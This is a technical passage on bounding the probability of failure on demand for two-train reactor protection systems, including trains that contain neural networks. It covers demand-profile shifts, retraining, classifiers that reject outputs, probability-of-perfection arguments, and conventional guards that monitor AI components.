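The worst-case bound uses only one number about the software, its average pfd, and the proof does not depend on how the software reaches its decisions. Worst-case allocation assumes the most damaging pattern of failures that the average allows. A neural network and a hand-written program that both have an average pfd of 0.001 therefore have the same bound in the six-class example, 7.32 in a million. Applying the bound to machine learning is an inference from the proof. Bishop and colleagues wrote about conventional software, and the papers on machine learning discussed below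 do not use their bound.

A trained network also fails in the way the bound assumes software fails. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input, so it repeats its errors. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the share of inputs it gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs. This is an average pfd, but over inputs instead of demands.

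The other premises concern the Y-train and the separation between the trains. The Y-train must contain no learned component, because the bound needs a reliable pfd for it in every class. (Learned components in both trains require a different method.)

Keeping the two trains separate takes more care with a neural network than with a hand-written program. The bound assumes that the X-train's software has no information about faults in the Y-train. A network trained on hundreds of plant signals might receive one that changes when the Y-train is out for maintenance, and its errors could then depend on that signal without anyone intending it. In the extreme case, the network would fail whenever the Y-train failed, and the pair would be no more reliable than the Y-train alone. Engineers can prevent this by giving the network only signals from the X-train's own sensors.

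If these premises hold, the remaining difficulty is to establish the average pfd and to know how long it stays valid.

### One demand, many predictions

A demand is a whole event, but developers of learned components usually measure performance per prediction, for example as the proportion of images that a network classifies correctly. Converting a per-prediction figure into a per-demand figure is difficult.

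Pai gives an example from aviation. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the way ahead, and a network looks for No Entry signs so that the system can warn a distracted crew. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and a rule confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The number 12 depends on the aircraft's speed, the distance from which the network must detect the sign, and the time the pilot needs to react and brake. Later detections do not count, just as a late trip does not count in a reactor. Under the safety analysis, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

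Pai treats the 12 images as independent trials. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 is about 0.00005, well within the limit of 0.0002. The network could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and stay within the limit, so a mediocre network seems to give a very reliable warning.

But consecutive images of the same sign are very similar, so if glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements, not to verify that a finished network meets them.

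A network that misses 10% of images misses an average of 1.2 out of 12, and the system fails when it misses at least seven. Without any assumption about independence, the system could fail on anywhere from zero to 1.2 / 7, or about 17%, of signs.

Pai argues that the requirements are valid because they follow mathematically from the safety target. That is true of the full set, which includes the limit on missed signs. The limit on missed images is not enough by itself, because a network could meet it and still miss far too many signs.

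Counting images also exaggerates the amount of evidence. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to measure the network's error rate to within 0.012. At 12 images per sign, 26,400 images cover only 2,200 approaches. Engineers would need about 15,000 approaches without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.

For a protection system, one test should therefore be one complete simulated event, from its first effect on the sensors to the deadline for action, and should include any rule that combines the network's successive outputs. The software's pfd is then the probability that the network and any such rule together fail to signal a shutdown in time, however many predictions the network makes during the event.

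### Retraining

When a learned component fails a test, engineers usually add examples, retrain it, and restart the count of successful tests. Retraining can change every parameter in the network, so engineers cannot point to a few altered lines and argue that the rest of the program behaves as before.

Training that improves a network in one respect can make it worse in another, so test results for one version are a poor guide to the performance of the next. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained a traffic-sign detector for a small ground robot in two ways. Ordinary training gave an average precision of 0.98. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, is meant to make the network less sensitive to small changes, but it reduced the average precision to about 0.81.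 On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3%, while on a collection of handwritten digits it lowered the error slightly.

The new tests should also use new demands. If developers add the failed tests to the training examples, the network may learn those cases without improving on similar ones. Even new demands provide weaker evidence if developers keep retraining until a version passes. A network with a pfd of 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing 4,603 tests. If developers produce 50 such versions and give each one its own 4,603 tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the successful one. Conventional software has the same problem, but retraining makes new versions much easier to produce.

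Retraining leaves the hardware figures and the shares of the demand classes unchanged, so the assessor needs to replace only the software's average pfd. Until the new tests are complete, the assessor in the six-class example can safely claim only the Y-train's figure, 466 in a million, for the pair. A component that continues to learn in service never has a fixed version to test, so the bound is useful only if engineers freeze the network before testing it.

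### When operation differs from the tests

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate how far the software's average pfd could rise when the demand profile in operation differs from the one in the tests.

Suppose that a program passes n(i) tests in each class i, and that its unknown pfd there is q(i). The chance of passing all the tests is at most e raised to the power −Σ n(i) × q(i). For a confidence level of 1 − α, Bishop and Povyakalo consider every set of pfds for which this expression is at least α. This means that

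Σ n(i) × q(i) ≤ ln(1/α).

They then look for the set with the highest average pfd in operation. If f(i) is the share of class i in operation, raising the average by a given amount through class i uses up less of the permitted total when f(i) / n(i) is high. The worst case therefore fills the classes in descending order of this ratio. If the first class can take everything, the limit is

pfd ≤ ln(1/α) × (largest f(i) / n(i)).

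The paper's example has five classes and 3,000 failure-free tests. If the profile in operation matches the tests, the pfd is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. Only six of the tests are in class 3, which makes up 0.2% of demands. If class 3 rises to 10.2% of demands, the upper bound on the pfd rises to 0.04, about 40 times higher. The simple formula gives 0.051, which is slightly too cautious. The bound rises so much because six successes show only that the pfd in class 3 is below about 0.39, and this uncertainty had little effect while class 3 demands were rare.

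Bishop and Povyakalo recommend running extra tests in advance. With 300 extra tests in class 3, the limit is 0.0022 after any rise of up to ten percentage points in one class. With 300 extra tests in every class (1,500 in total), the limit stays at 0.001 after any such rise.

Their calculation covers the software alone. For a pair of trains, the Y-train's pfd matters too, and the same reasoning leads to a new order for worst-case allocation. This extension is not in their paper. Let t(i) be the share of class i in the tests and f(i) its share in operation. The tests give the average

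PXs = Σ t(i) × pXs(i),

but the software term of the system pfd depends on the shares in operation:

Σ f(i) × pXs(i) × pY(i).

Write a(i) for t(i) × pXs(i), the part of the measured average that comes from class i. The software term is then

Σ a(i) × pY(i) × f(i) / t(i).

The values of a(i) add up to PXs, and none can exceed t(i) × (1 − pXh(i)). This is the original allocation problem with a different value for each class. The analyst now fills the classes in descending order of pY(i) × f(i) / t(i), the Y-train's pfd multiplied by the ratio of operational to test frequency.

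In the six-class example, suppose engineers tested the software with the original profile and measured an average pfd of 0.001. In operation, class 3 turns out to be ten times as common, and class 6 is correspondingly less common.

| Demand class i | Share in tests, t(i) | Share in operation, f(i) | pY(i) | pY(i) × f(i) / t(i) | Part of software's average pfd, a(i) | Software term, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
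| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.00089964 | 62.97 |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.00000994 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.00008955 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.00000087 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.8919 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 |

The software term is 63.8 in a million and the hardware term is 0.2, so the bound rises from 7.3 to 64 in a million. This happens even though fewer than 1% of demands have moved to another class.

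An analyst who updated the shares but kept 0.001 as the software's average pfd would get only 7.35 in a million. But 0.001 is the average in the tests. In the worst case, the program fails on practically every class 3 demand, so its average in operation is 0.0091.

The same classes are full as before the change, so the old order would have given the same result here. If class 4 had become ten times as common instead, it would have the highest product, 0.06, and take the whole average. The bound would then be 61.7 in a million, whereas the old order would give 8.8 in a million.

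Some much larger changes have almost no effect on the bound. If class 5 rose from 9% to 90% of demands and class 6 fell to 9%, the bound would be 7.37 in a million. The Y-train is so reliable in class 5 that, even with ten times the weight, the class contributes less to the bound than classes 1 to 4. A change of profile can multiply the software term by at most the largest ratio f(i) / t(i). This limit does not apply if a class is missing from the tests, and the analyst must then assume that the software fails on every demand in that class.

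The products also show where extra tests would help most. If 459 failure-free tests in class 3 show that the software's pfd there is at most 0.01, class 3 can contribute at most 0.63 in a million to the software term after the tenfold rise. Most of the software's average pfd then moves to class 4, and the bound falls from 64 to 7.0 in a million.

### A shift inside a class

The calculation above works because the analyst knows how common each class was in the tests and can estimate how common it is in operation. A change in the mix of demands within a class is harder to handle because the analyst cannot detect it from the shares of the classes, which stay the same.

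Suppose that in 0.1% of class 6 tests the sensor signals are unusually noisy, and the network fails on all of these. These failures make up 0.0009 of all tests, which is consistent with an average pfd of 0.001. After some years the sensors have aged, and 10% of class 6 demands arrive with noisy signals. Class 6 still makes up 90% of demands, so the analyst's bound remains at 7.3 in a million. But the two trains now fail together on 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.0004 of demands, or 36 in a million, in class 6 alone.

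An analyst who had listed the noisy demands as a separate class would have found this. Their share rises by a factor of 100, from 0.0009 to 0.09, and multiplying that factor by the Y-train's pfd of 0.0004 gives 0.04. This is higher than the figure for any other class, and the bound becomes 37 in a million. However, noise in the X-train's signals does not affect which valves must close, so an analyst has no reason to record it unless someone already suspects that the network is sensitive to it.

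A hand-written program can have the same weakness, but its developers can read the code to find which conditions change its behaviour. A neural network's behaviour might depend on a combination of signals that nobody has a name for.

The Y-train has its own sensors and no learned component, so the ageing of the X-train's sensors does not change the Y-train's pfd. Even if the network failed on every demand, the pair would still be as reliable as the Y-train alone.

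### Estimating reliability by region or situation

Researchers have tried to estimate where a learned component is unreliable by dividing its inputs into smaller groups. These estimates could provide some of the information about the software that worst-case allocation lacks.

Dong and colleagues divide the input space into small cells. For each cell, they estimate the share of operational inputs that falls in it and the proportion of its inputs that the component misclassifies. Multiplying the two and adding over all cells gives the probability of misclassification. This sum has the same form as an average pfd, with cells in place of demand classes.

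The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. In the paper's first example, the inputs are points in a square, and the closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. Dong and colleagues therefore use 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the available data, then test the classifier on random points in each cell to estimate how often it is wrong.

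Most cells may contain no data, so their correct labels are unknown. Dong and colleagues assign each empty cell the label that the classifier gives most often in that cell. If the classifier is wrong about most of an empty cell, the method counts its errors there as correct answers.

This may explain why the estimates are so favourable. In the first example, the estimated probability of misclassification is 0.0049, but the classifier misclassified 0.018 of the test points, nearly four times the estimate. In another example with sparse data, the estimate is 0.0083 and the test error is 0.08, almost ten times as high. With dense data, the figures are 0.0052 and 0.0079. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness, meaning that its answers rarely change within a cell. But the gap is widest where the data are sparsest, as one would expect if the estimates miss errors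 in empty cells. They also warn that the method needs another way to label regions where the classifier performs very badly.

Images cause a further problem because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers (eight for the digits) before estimating how common it is, and examine only a random sample of small neighbourhoods around known images. They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle and to the ground robot. The method shows how to combine the demand profile with local tests, but its estimates are not conservative enough to use in a bound.

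A more recent method uses broader divisions that people can recognise. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide operating conditions into "situations", such as rain at night, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. The component can collect these records in "shadow mode", in which it processes real data but controls nothing.

In each situation, the estimated probability of success after s successes in n cases is (s + 1) / (n + 2). Chu and colleagues used the same formula for their tests of the reactor system, but for failures instead of successes. Herd and colleagues also report an uncertainty of 2 / (n + 2), which shrinks as n grows. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, it adds 0.8 of the observation to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

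They first simulated 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then applied the method to a network that detects objects in photographs of road traffic. The table gives the results for people.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
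| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The component performed much worse in fog at dawn or dusk than its overall rate of 0.653 suggests. With only 22 cases in these conditions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.08 to 0.45, and even its upper end is well below the overall rate. The interval would be wider still if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image.

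Herd and colleagues get the same average, 0.653, whether they pool the records or combine the separate estimates for each situation. For the bound, the division into situations would be useful because it gives separate figures. An analyst could divide each demand class by situation, using the same Y-train pfd for every situation within a class. Fog would then have its own ratio of operational to test frequency, so a change in the weather would no longer cause a hidden shift within a class. Where a situation had enough tests, the results would also put an upper limit on the software's pfd there. Combining the division with the bound in this way is again an inference.

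The figures in the table are based on counts of people in images, not demands, so an analyst could not use them as pfds even for a road vehicle. Herd and colleagues assume a constant failure rate within each situation, but note that failures may cluster in narrower conditions, such as dark clothing at night. Their method gives old and new observations the same weight, so it responds slowly if performance drifts. It also covers only listed situations. Twenty yes-or-no conditions produce more than a million situations, most of which would have no data.

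Shadow mode in a protection system provides very little evidence about how often a network would miss a real demand, because real demands are rare. A network that made one judgement per second would make about 31.5 million in a year, nearly all of them while the plant was running normally. Those judgements would show how often the network would have caused a needless shutdown.

### Classifiers that decline to answer

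A classifier can be given a check that rejects an answer when it is probably wrong. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this. One kind of check examines the input for signs that it differs from the training data. Another rejects the output if the classifier's confidence score is below a threshold, which the paper set at 80%. The paper also combined the two.

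The effect of a rejection on the pfd depends on how the protection system responds. During a real demand, a rejection is a success if the system shuts down the plant whenever the classifier declines, but a failure if the system waits for a definite answer. Khokhar and colleagues tested no plant protection system, so applying their results to one is an inference, but one of their cases shows how much this choice matters. A classifier for detecting attacks on a computer network was wrong in 12.3% of cases. With both checks, it was wrong in 2.5% and declined in 22.3%. Counting rejections as successes therefore cuts the failure rate by a factor of about five, while counting them as failures doubles it to 24.8%.

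If a check of this kind reduced the software's average pfd in the six-class example from 0.001 to 0.0002, also a factor of five, the worst-case bound would fall from 7.32 to 1.72 in a million. The assessor would have to test the classifier and its check together to justify the new average, since errors in the experiments included false alarms as well as missed attacks.

The check also rejects correct answers. In the case above, 56% of the rejected answers were correct. Results on other data varied widely. For faults in a control system, the same combination reduced wrong answers from 12.6% to almost zero and rejected hardly any correct ones. For errors in a computer system, it reduced wrong answers from 6.2% to 1.4%, and about half of the rejected answers were correct.

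Confidence thresholds performed poorly on kinds of input that were absent from the training data. Khokhar and colleagues tested this by leaving certain attacks and faults out of training. The confidence threshold rejected none of them in two of the three datasets and 4% in the third, because the classifier gave wrong answers with high confidence. A check on the input rejected between 82% and 100%. With altered photographs, the confidence threshold rejected between 26% and 90%, depending on the collection. Protection against a changed profile therefore requires a check on the inputs, since confidence may remain high when the network has become unreliable.

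*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a check for vehicles that drive in a convoy. The check measures how far the colours of a camera image differ from those in the training data, and calculates how often a difference that large would arise by chance. If this probability is 1% or less for red, green or blue, the system treats the network's reading of a traffic sign as unreliable and can switch to a simpler driving mode. Because each of the three colours is tested at 1%, up to 3% of ordinary images would fail the check by chance.

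A 3% false alarm rate might be tolerable if the response is to drive more cautiously, but not if it is to shut down a reactor. A network that makes one judgement per second makes about 315 million in ten years. If a single rejection causes a shutdown, limiting needless shutdowns from this source to one in ten years requires a rejection rate of about 3 in a billion during normal running. Khokhar and colleagues' experiments had rejection rates millions of times higher, though their test data deliberately included many attacks, faults and unfamiliar inputs.

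Engineers could require several rejections in a row before the system shuts down the plant. This would help most if the rejections were independent, but successive readings are as similar as successive images of a road sign. An ageing sensor could cause a long run of rejections in a plant that is otherwise running normally. Waiting also leaves less time to respond to a real demand.

Another option is to pass the decision to another component. Khokhar and colleagues tested a sequence of classifiers in which each one handles an input only if the previous one rejects it. When the last classifier always gave an answer, the system accepted every input, including all the unfamiliar ones in the tests on numerical data. In the X-train, the last step could instead compare one reading with a fixed limit. A rejection would then cause a shutdown only if that reading was outside its limit, which would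 prevent most needless shutdowns. But the X-train would fail on any demand where the software rejected the input and the comparison didn't trigger a shutdown, so the engineers would have to include these cases in the software's pfd.

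## When the simpler train may be free of design faults

The worst-case bound assumes that the Y-train has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that it has any. If an assessor knows this probability and the X-train's pfd, the system pfd is at most the product of the two. Their paper mostly treats both trains as software, but one author's work on Sizewell B prompted it, and the argument also applies to a hard-wired Y-train.

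### The argument step by step

Littlewood and Rushby call a train "perfect" if it will never fail dangerously because of a design fault, however many demands it meets. The definition excludes random hardware failures. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against a detailed specification, which may be wrong. For example, if the specification gives the wrong trip limit, a train that applies that limit as specified is correct but not perfect.

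Let PX be the X-train's pfd and q the probability that the Y-train is imperfect. The argument has three steps.

1. A perfect Y-train never fails, so both trains can fail on a demand only if the X-train fails and the Y-train is imperfect.
2. Knowing that the Y-train is imperfect says nothing about whether the X-train will fail on the next demand. The probability that the X-train fails and the Y-train is imperfect is therefore PX × q.
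3. An imperfect Y-train may still handle the demand, so the system pfd is at most PX × q.

If the X-train fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and the Y-train has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system pfd is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

A train already built is either perfect or not, but its perfection can still be given a probability. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this with two urns. The first holds a ball for every possible demand, and the ball is black if the X-train fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every Y-train that similar engineers using the same methods might have built, and the ball is black if that train is imperfect. Each demand is a draw from the first urn, and building the Y-train is a single draw from the second. The draws are independent, so the probability that both balls are black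 is PX × q.

Multiplying the two trains' pfds does not generally give the system's pfd, because the same demand may be hard for both trains. But whether the Y-train is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next, so a hard demand cannot make imperfection more likely.

The argument does not work with other global properties. For example, a valid proof of correctness is a property of the whole train, but the train can still fail if the proof relies on a wrong specification, so the first step of the argument would no longer hold.

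The product is an average over the Y-trains that might have been built. With the figures above, 99 out of 100 pairs of trains would never fail through design faults, and the remaining pair might fail on 1 in 1,000 demands. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a reactor might place two demands a year on its protection system for 50 years. The chance of any joint failure over those 100 demands is at most about 0.001. Because only 1 pair in 100 could fail this way, the chance could never exceed 0.01 however long the plant ran.

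### Dependence between beliefs

An assessor won't know PX or q exactly and so has to average their product over all the values that seem possible. As with uncertain software and hardware pfds, this average is higher than the product of the means of PX and q if a high PX tends to go with a high q.

In Littlewood and Rushby's example of how such a link arises, an assessor who sees the X-train fail in a test may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose some confidence in the Y-train as well.

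To see how much this can matter, suppose both trains rely on the same accident analysis, which has a 90% chance of being good.

| Accident analysis | Probability | PX | q | PX × q, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.055 | 302.5 |
| Mean | | 0.001 | 0.01 | 32.5 |

The means are the same as in the first example, but the system pfd can now be as high as 32.5 in a million instead of 10. The extra 22.5 in a million is the covariance between the assessor's two beliefs.

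Littlewood and Rushby argue that only causes common to both trains can link the X-train's pfd to confidence in the Y-train's perfection, and that variation in the difficulty of demands cannot. If the X-train fails more often on some kinds of demand, this should not affect confidence in the Y-train's perfection, because a machine-checked proof covers every case equally well. Similarly, a hard-to-verify part of the Y-train should not change the X-train's pfd, which is estimated from tests. The argument about machine-checked proof is weaker when confidence in the Y-train comes from expert review, since reviewers may have difficulty with the same demands as the X-train's programmers.

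### The added term for shared causes

To allow for shared causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that something has gone wrong at a higher level, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. In that case they assume the worst, that the X-train fails on every demand and the Y-train is imperfect. The system pfd is then at most

C + (1 − C) × PX × q,

where PX and q now describe the trains in the absence of such a cause. Since C is small, the simpler C + PX × q is almost the same and slightly more cautious.

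They consider values as low as one in 10 million plausible for C itself, but suggest 0.00001, taken from official limits on reliability claims, so that C also covers any remaining dependence between the assessor's beliefs. With a PX of 0.001 and a q of 0.01, the result is 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00002, or 20 in a million.

C accounts for the dependence between the beliefs only if it is at least as large as their covariance. In the accident-analysis example, the covariance is 22.5 in a million, so a C of 10 in a million is too small, and the claim of 20 in a million is lower than the true average of 32.5 in a million. An assessor who suspects a shared weakness should estimate its effect directly instead of relying on a standard value.

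The claimed failure probability also cannot be lower than C. If PX and q were both 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but adding C would still bring the total to about 10 in a million. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that this makes the method too coarse for systems that need extremely low failure probabilities, because C combines real shared causes with mere dependence between beliefs.

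### Justifying a probability of perfection

The method depends on a credible value for q. For software, Littlewood and Rushby would accept as evidence a formal specification shown to capture the critical safety properties, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. An assessor must also consider how much of the train the proof covers, including its sensors and actuators, and whether the proof tools are sound.

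Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. They use 0.01 in their example because it is cautious. They cite the very good service record of aircraft software as indirect support, and they interpret the checks that certification requires as evidence that the software may be perfect.

Testing alone is a poor way to establish perfection, because a train that passes every test may just have a very low pfd. Suppose an assessor is initially 90% sure that a train is perfect. If an imperfect train would have a pfd of 0.001, passing 10,000 tests raises this confidence to 99.9995%. But if an imperfect train would have a pfd of one in a million, it would pass all 10,000 tests 99% of the time, so passing them raises confidence only to 90.1%.

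Prior confidence makes tests more informative. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failure, it has about an even chance of surviving another n hours. If assessors were already 95% confident that it had no faults, they could expect about 10n more hours without failure.

### Quasi-perfection

Zhao and colleagues avoid the difficulty of telling a perfect train from a nearly perfect one by treating both alike. They call a train "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is at most some very small value ε. If q is now the probability that the Y-train is not quasi-perfect, the system pfd is at most

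ε × (1 − q) + PX × q.

The first term covers a quasi-perfect Y-train, which may fail on a proportion ε of demands. In the worst case, these failures coincide with those of the X-train.

They illustrate the advantage with figures loosely based on the Knight–Leveson experiment, in which 6 of 27 programs never failed. They assume that at least 22% of the programs a development process produces are perfect and at least 7.4% have a pfd above 0.0014. They then calculate how far failure-free tests lower the highest possible value of q.

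| Failure-free tests | Highest probability that the program is not perfect | Highest probability that its pfd exceeds one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 100,000 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.760 | 0.00014 |

Tests soon rule out the bad programs, but they can't distinguish a perfect program from one with an arbitrarily small pfd, so the middle column stops falling at 0.760. The last column falls almost to zero, but only after far more than 1/ε (here a million) tests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is modest for realistic numbers of tests.

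A larger ε needs fewer tests but raises the bound. If a plant expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 0.0001 would give about a 99% chance of no failure, and tens of thousands of simulated demands could provide useful evidence for it. But the bound could then never be lower than about 100 in a million unless PX itself was lower.

### Separate beliefs about each train

An assessor may be able to state a belief about each train but not how the two beliefs are related. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, derive bounds that need only the separate beliefs. In one of their results, the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. If the assessor is 95% confident that PX is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that q is below 0.0001, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that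 the system pfd is below one in 100 million.

This is a confidence statement, and the mean pfd can be much higher than the bound. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, ε is one in 10 million, and the assessor is 95% confident that PX is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that q is below 0.01. The assessor can then be 90% confident that the system pfd is below two in 10 million, yet the mean could be as high as about 0.05. In the worst case, there is a 0.05 probability that both claims are wrong together, and both trains always fail when they are.

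The bound on the mean is much lower if the assessor can also limit how wrong the claims could be. If the assessor is certain that PX is at most 0.001 and q is at most 0.1, the mean is at most 5.2 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the case where both claims are wrong (0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 in a million), so the result depends mainly on the two limits the assessor treats as certain.

A reviewer asked Zhao and colleagues why assessors who could not describe a complete distribution would be willing to state a few points on it, when a mistake would have the same legal consequences. They replied that their method makes the task much easier, and that an assessor who cannot state even these few points should not make the claim.

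### Popov's objection

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, examines what happens when an assessor uses this model to learn from tests. Littlewood and Rushby say their bound assumes that an imperfect Y-train fails whenever the X-train does. Popov builds this assumption into the assessor's prior beliefs, then updates those beliefs with each train's test results.

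In Popov's example, the Y-train starts with a 50% chance of being perfect and the pair goes through 5,000 tests. If the X-train fails once and the Y-train handles that demand, the assessor must conclude that the Y-train is certainly perfect, because an imperfect one would have failed too. Strangely, a single failure of the less reliable train therefore makes the pair appear infallible.

If the Y-train fails once instead, it is certainly imperfect, and under the same assumption the pair is no better than the X-train alone. An assessor who records only whether the pair failed would count all 5,000 tests as successes and become more confident in the pair, even though the testing had shown that the Y-train is imperfect.

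Popov shows that this conservative assumption is unsafe when built into a prior. The bound does not need it, because whatever the pattern of failures, the two trains can fail together only if the X-train fails and the Y-train is imperfect. An assessor can therefore use a more realistic model to learn from the tests and apply the bound only at the end. Popov also finds that beliefs about PX and q that started out independent may become dependent even after failure-free tests, so the assessor must check that they are still independent before multiplying them.

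For a hardware-only Y-train, a failed test may mean only that a relay has broken. If the train fails on the same demand again after the repair, it has a design fault, and q becomes 1. Littlewood and Rushby would then require replacing the whole train, since finding one fault during the final assessment invalidates the argument that there were none.

### Combining the two bounds

Worst-case allocation includes random hardware failures in both trains but assumes that the Y-train has no design faults, whereas Littlewood and Rushby allow for design faults but ignore random hardware failures, which they consider small by comparison and easy to add.

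The product of PX and q requires no demand classes or hardware pfds. A train without design faults has none under any demand profile, so when the profile changes, q stays the same and only PX has to be recalculated.

Neither paper combines the two bounds, but basic probability is enough to do so. Let q be the probability that the Y-train has a design fault. If it has none, the worst-case bound applies. If it has one, assume that the Y-train fails whenever the X-train does, so that the system pfd equals PX. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

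system pfd ≤ (1 − q) × worst-case bound + q × PX.

In the six-class example, the worst-case bound is 7.32 in a million and the X-train's pfd is 1,136 in a million, including its hardware. For a q of 0.01, the combined bound is

0.99 × 7.32 + 0.01 × 1,136 = 18.6 in a million,

or about 19 in a million.

| Probability q of a design fault in the Y-train | Combined bound, per million demands | Share due to design faults in the Y-train |
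|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 7.4 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 8.5 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 18.6 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 120 | 95% |

The design-fault term is larger than the other term once q exceeds about 0.0064. At a q of 0.01, better evidence about the Y-train's design therefore lowers the combined bound more than better hardware does. Halving the Y-train's pfd in classes 3 and 4 lowers the bound from 18.6 to 15.4 in a million, while reducing q to 0.001 lowers it to 8.5. Better software in the X-train reduces both terms. If its average pfd were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the combined bound would be 3.4 in a million.

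Information about demand classes is still valuable when the Y-train may have a design fault. Without it, an assessor would have to replace the worst-case bound with the Y-train's hardware pfd of 466 in a million. The combined figure would then be 473 in a million, about 25 times higher than with the information.

The combined bound requires all the premises of worst-case allocation except the absence of design faults in the Y-train. It also requires a new kind of independence, in that the assessor must believe the X-train would be no less reliable if the Y-train turned out to have a design fault. If the assessor would instead take such a fault as a sign that the engineers had misunderstood the plant, and so raise the X-train's pfd tenfold, the design-fault term would also rise tenfold and the total would be about 120 in a million.

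Adding C is one way to allow for this. A C of 0.00001 raises the combined bound for a q of 0.01 to about 29 in a million. C should cover only shared causes that the list of demand classes leaves out, because the worst-case bound already includes earthquakes and other listed events.

If the assessor can claim only quasi-perfection for the Y-train's design, they must add ε to the worst-case bound in the formula. An ε of one in a million raises the total from 18.6 to 19.6 in a million.

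The assumption about an imperfect Y-train is very cautious, since a real design fault might affect only a few demands. In the earlier example of slow leaks, a wrong trip limit made the Y-train fail on 50 demands in a million. If an assessor could show that no design fault would affect more than 50 demands in a million, the design-fault term would add at most 0.5 in a million (0.01 × 50) to the worst-case bound. Statistical tests of the Y-train could support such a limit, but showing it with 99% confidence would take about 92,000 failure-free tests.

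### Simple guards for AI components

The same reasoning applies to systems in which the complex component uses AI. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand most learned components well enough to assure them directly. They propose surrounding these components with simpler guards that check the components' behaviour during operation and intervene when necessary. A system is "assuredly guarded" if conventionally engineered guards can check and enforce its critical properties without using AI to perceive the world or to act.

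One of their examples is an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft leaves this area, and a conventional guidance system can take over and bring it back. Together, these two systems act as a guard. If engineers assure the guard strongly enough to claim that it may be perfect, they can make very strong claims about the safety of the whole aircraft, however unreliable the AI is at choosing its route.

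The AI acts continuously here, so Littlewood and Rushby use a failure rate instead of a pfd. The rate of unsafe failures is at most the AI's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the guard is imperfect, plus the rate of failures in anything the two share. For example, if the AI would leave the permitted airspace once in 1,000 hours and the guard has a 0.001 chance of being imperfect, the product is one failure in a million hours. A satellite receiver they shared could easily fail more often than that.

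A protection system with a neural network in the X-train and simple hard-wired logic in the Y-train would fit the definition of an assuredly guarded system. The Y-train reads pressure or temperature directly from a sensor and needs no learned component to interpret it. A self-driving car is harder to guard because something has to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, and guards that use machine learning for this lose the assurance that makes them valuable.

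Cars already have conventional guards, such as automatic emergency braking, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider them crude. They mainly prevent forward collisions, while one American study sorted accidents into 37 categories. The AI also has to plan around the guard, and may reject a safe manoeuvre because it would trigger sudden braking. Designers can sometimes change the task instead. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need sophisticated perception, so a conventional guard may be enough.

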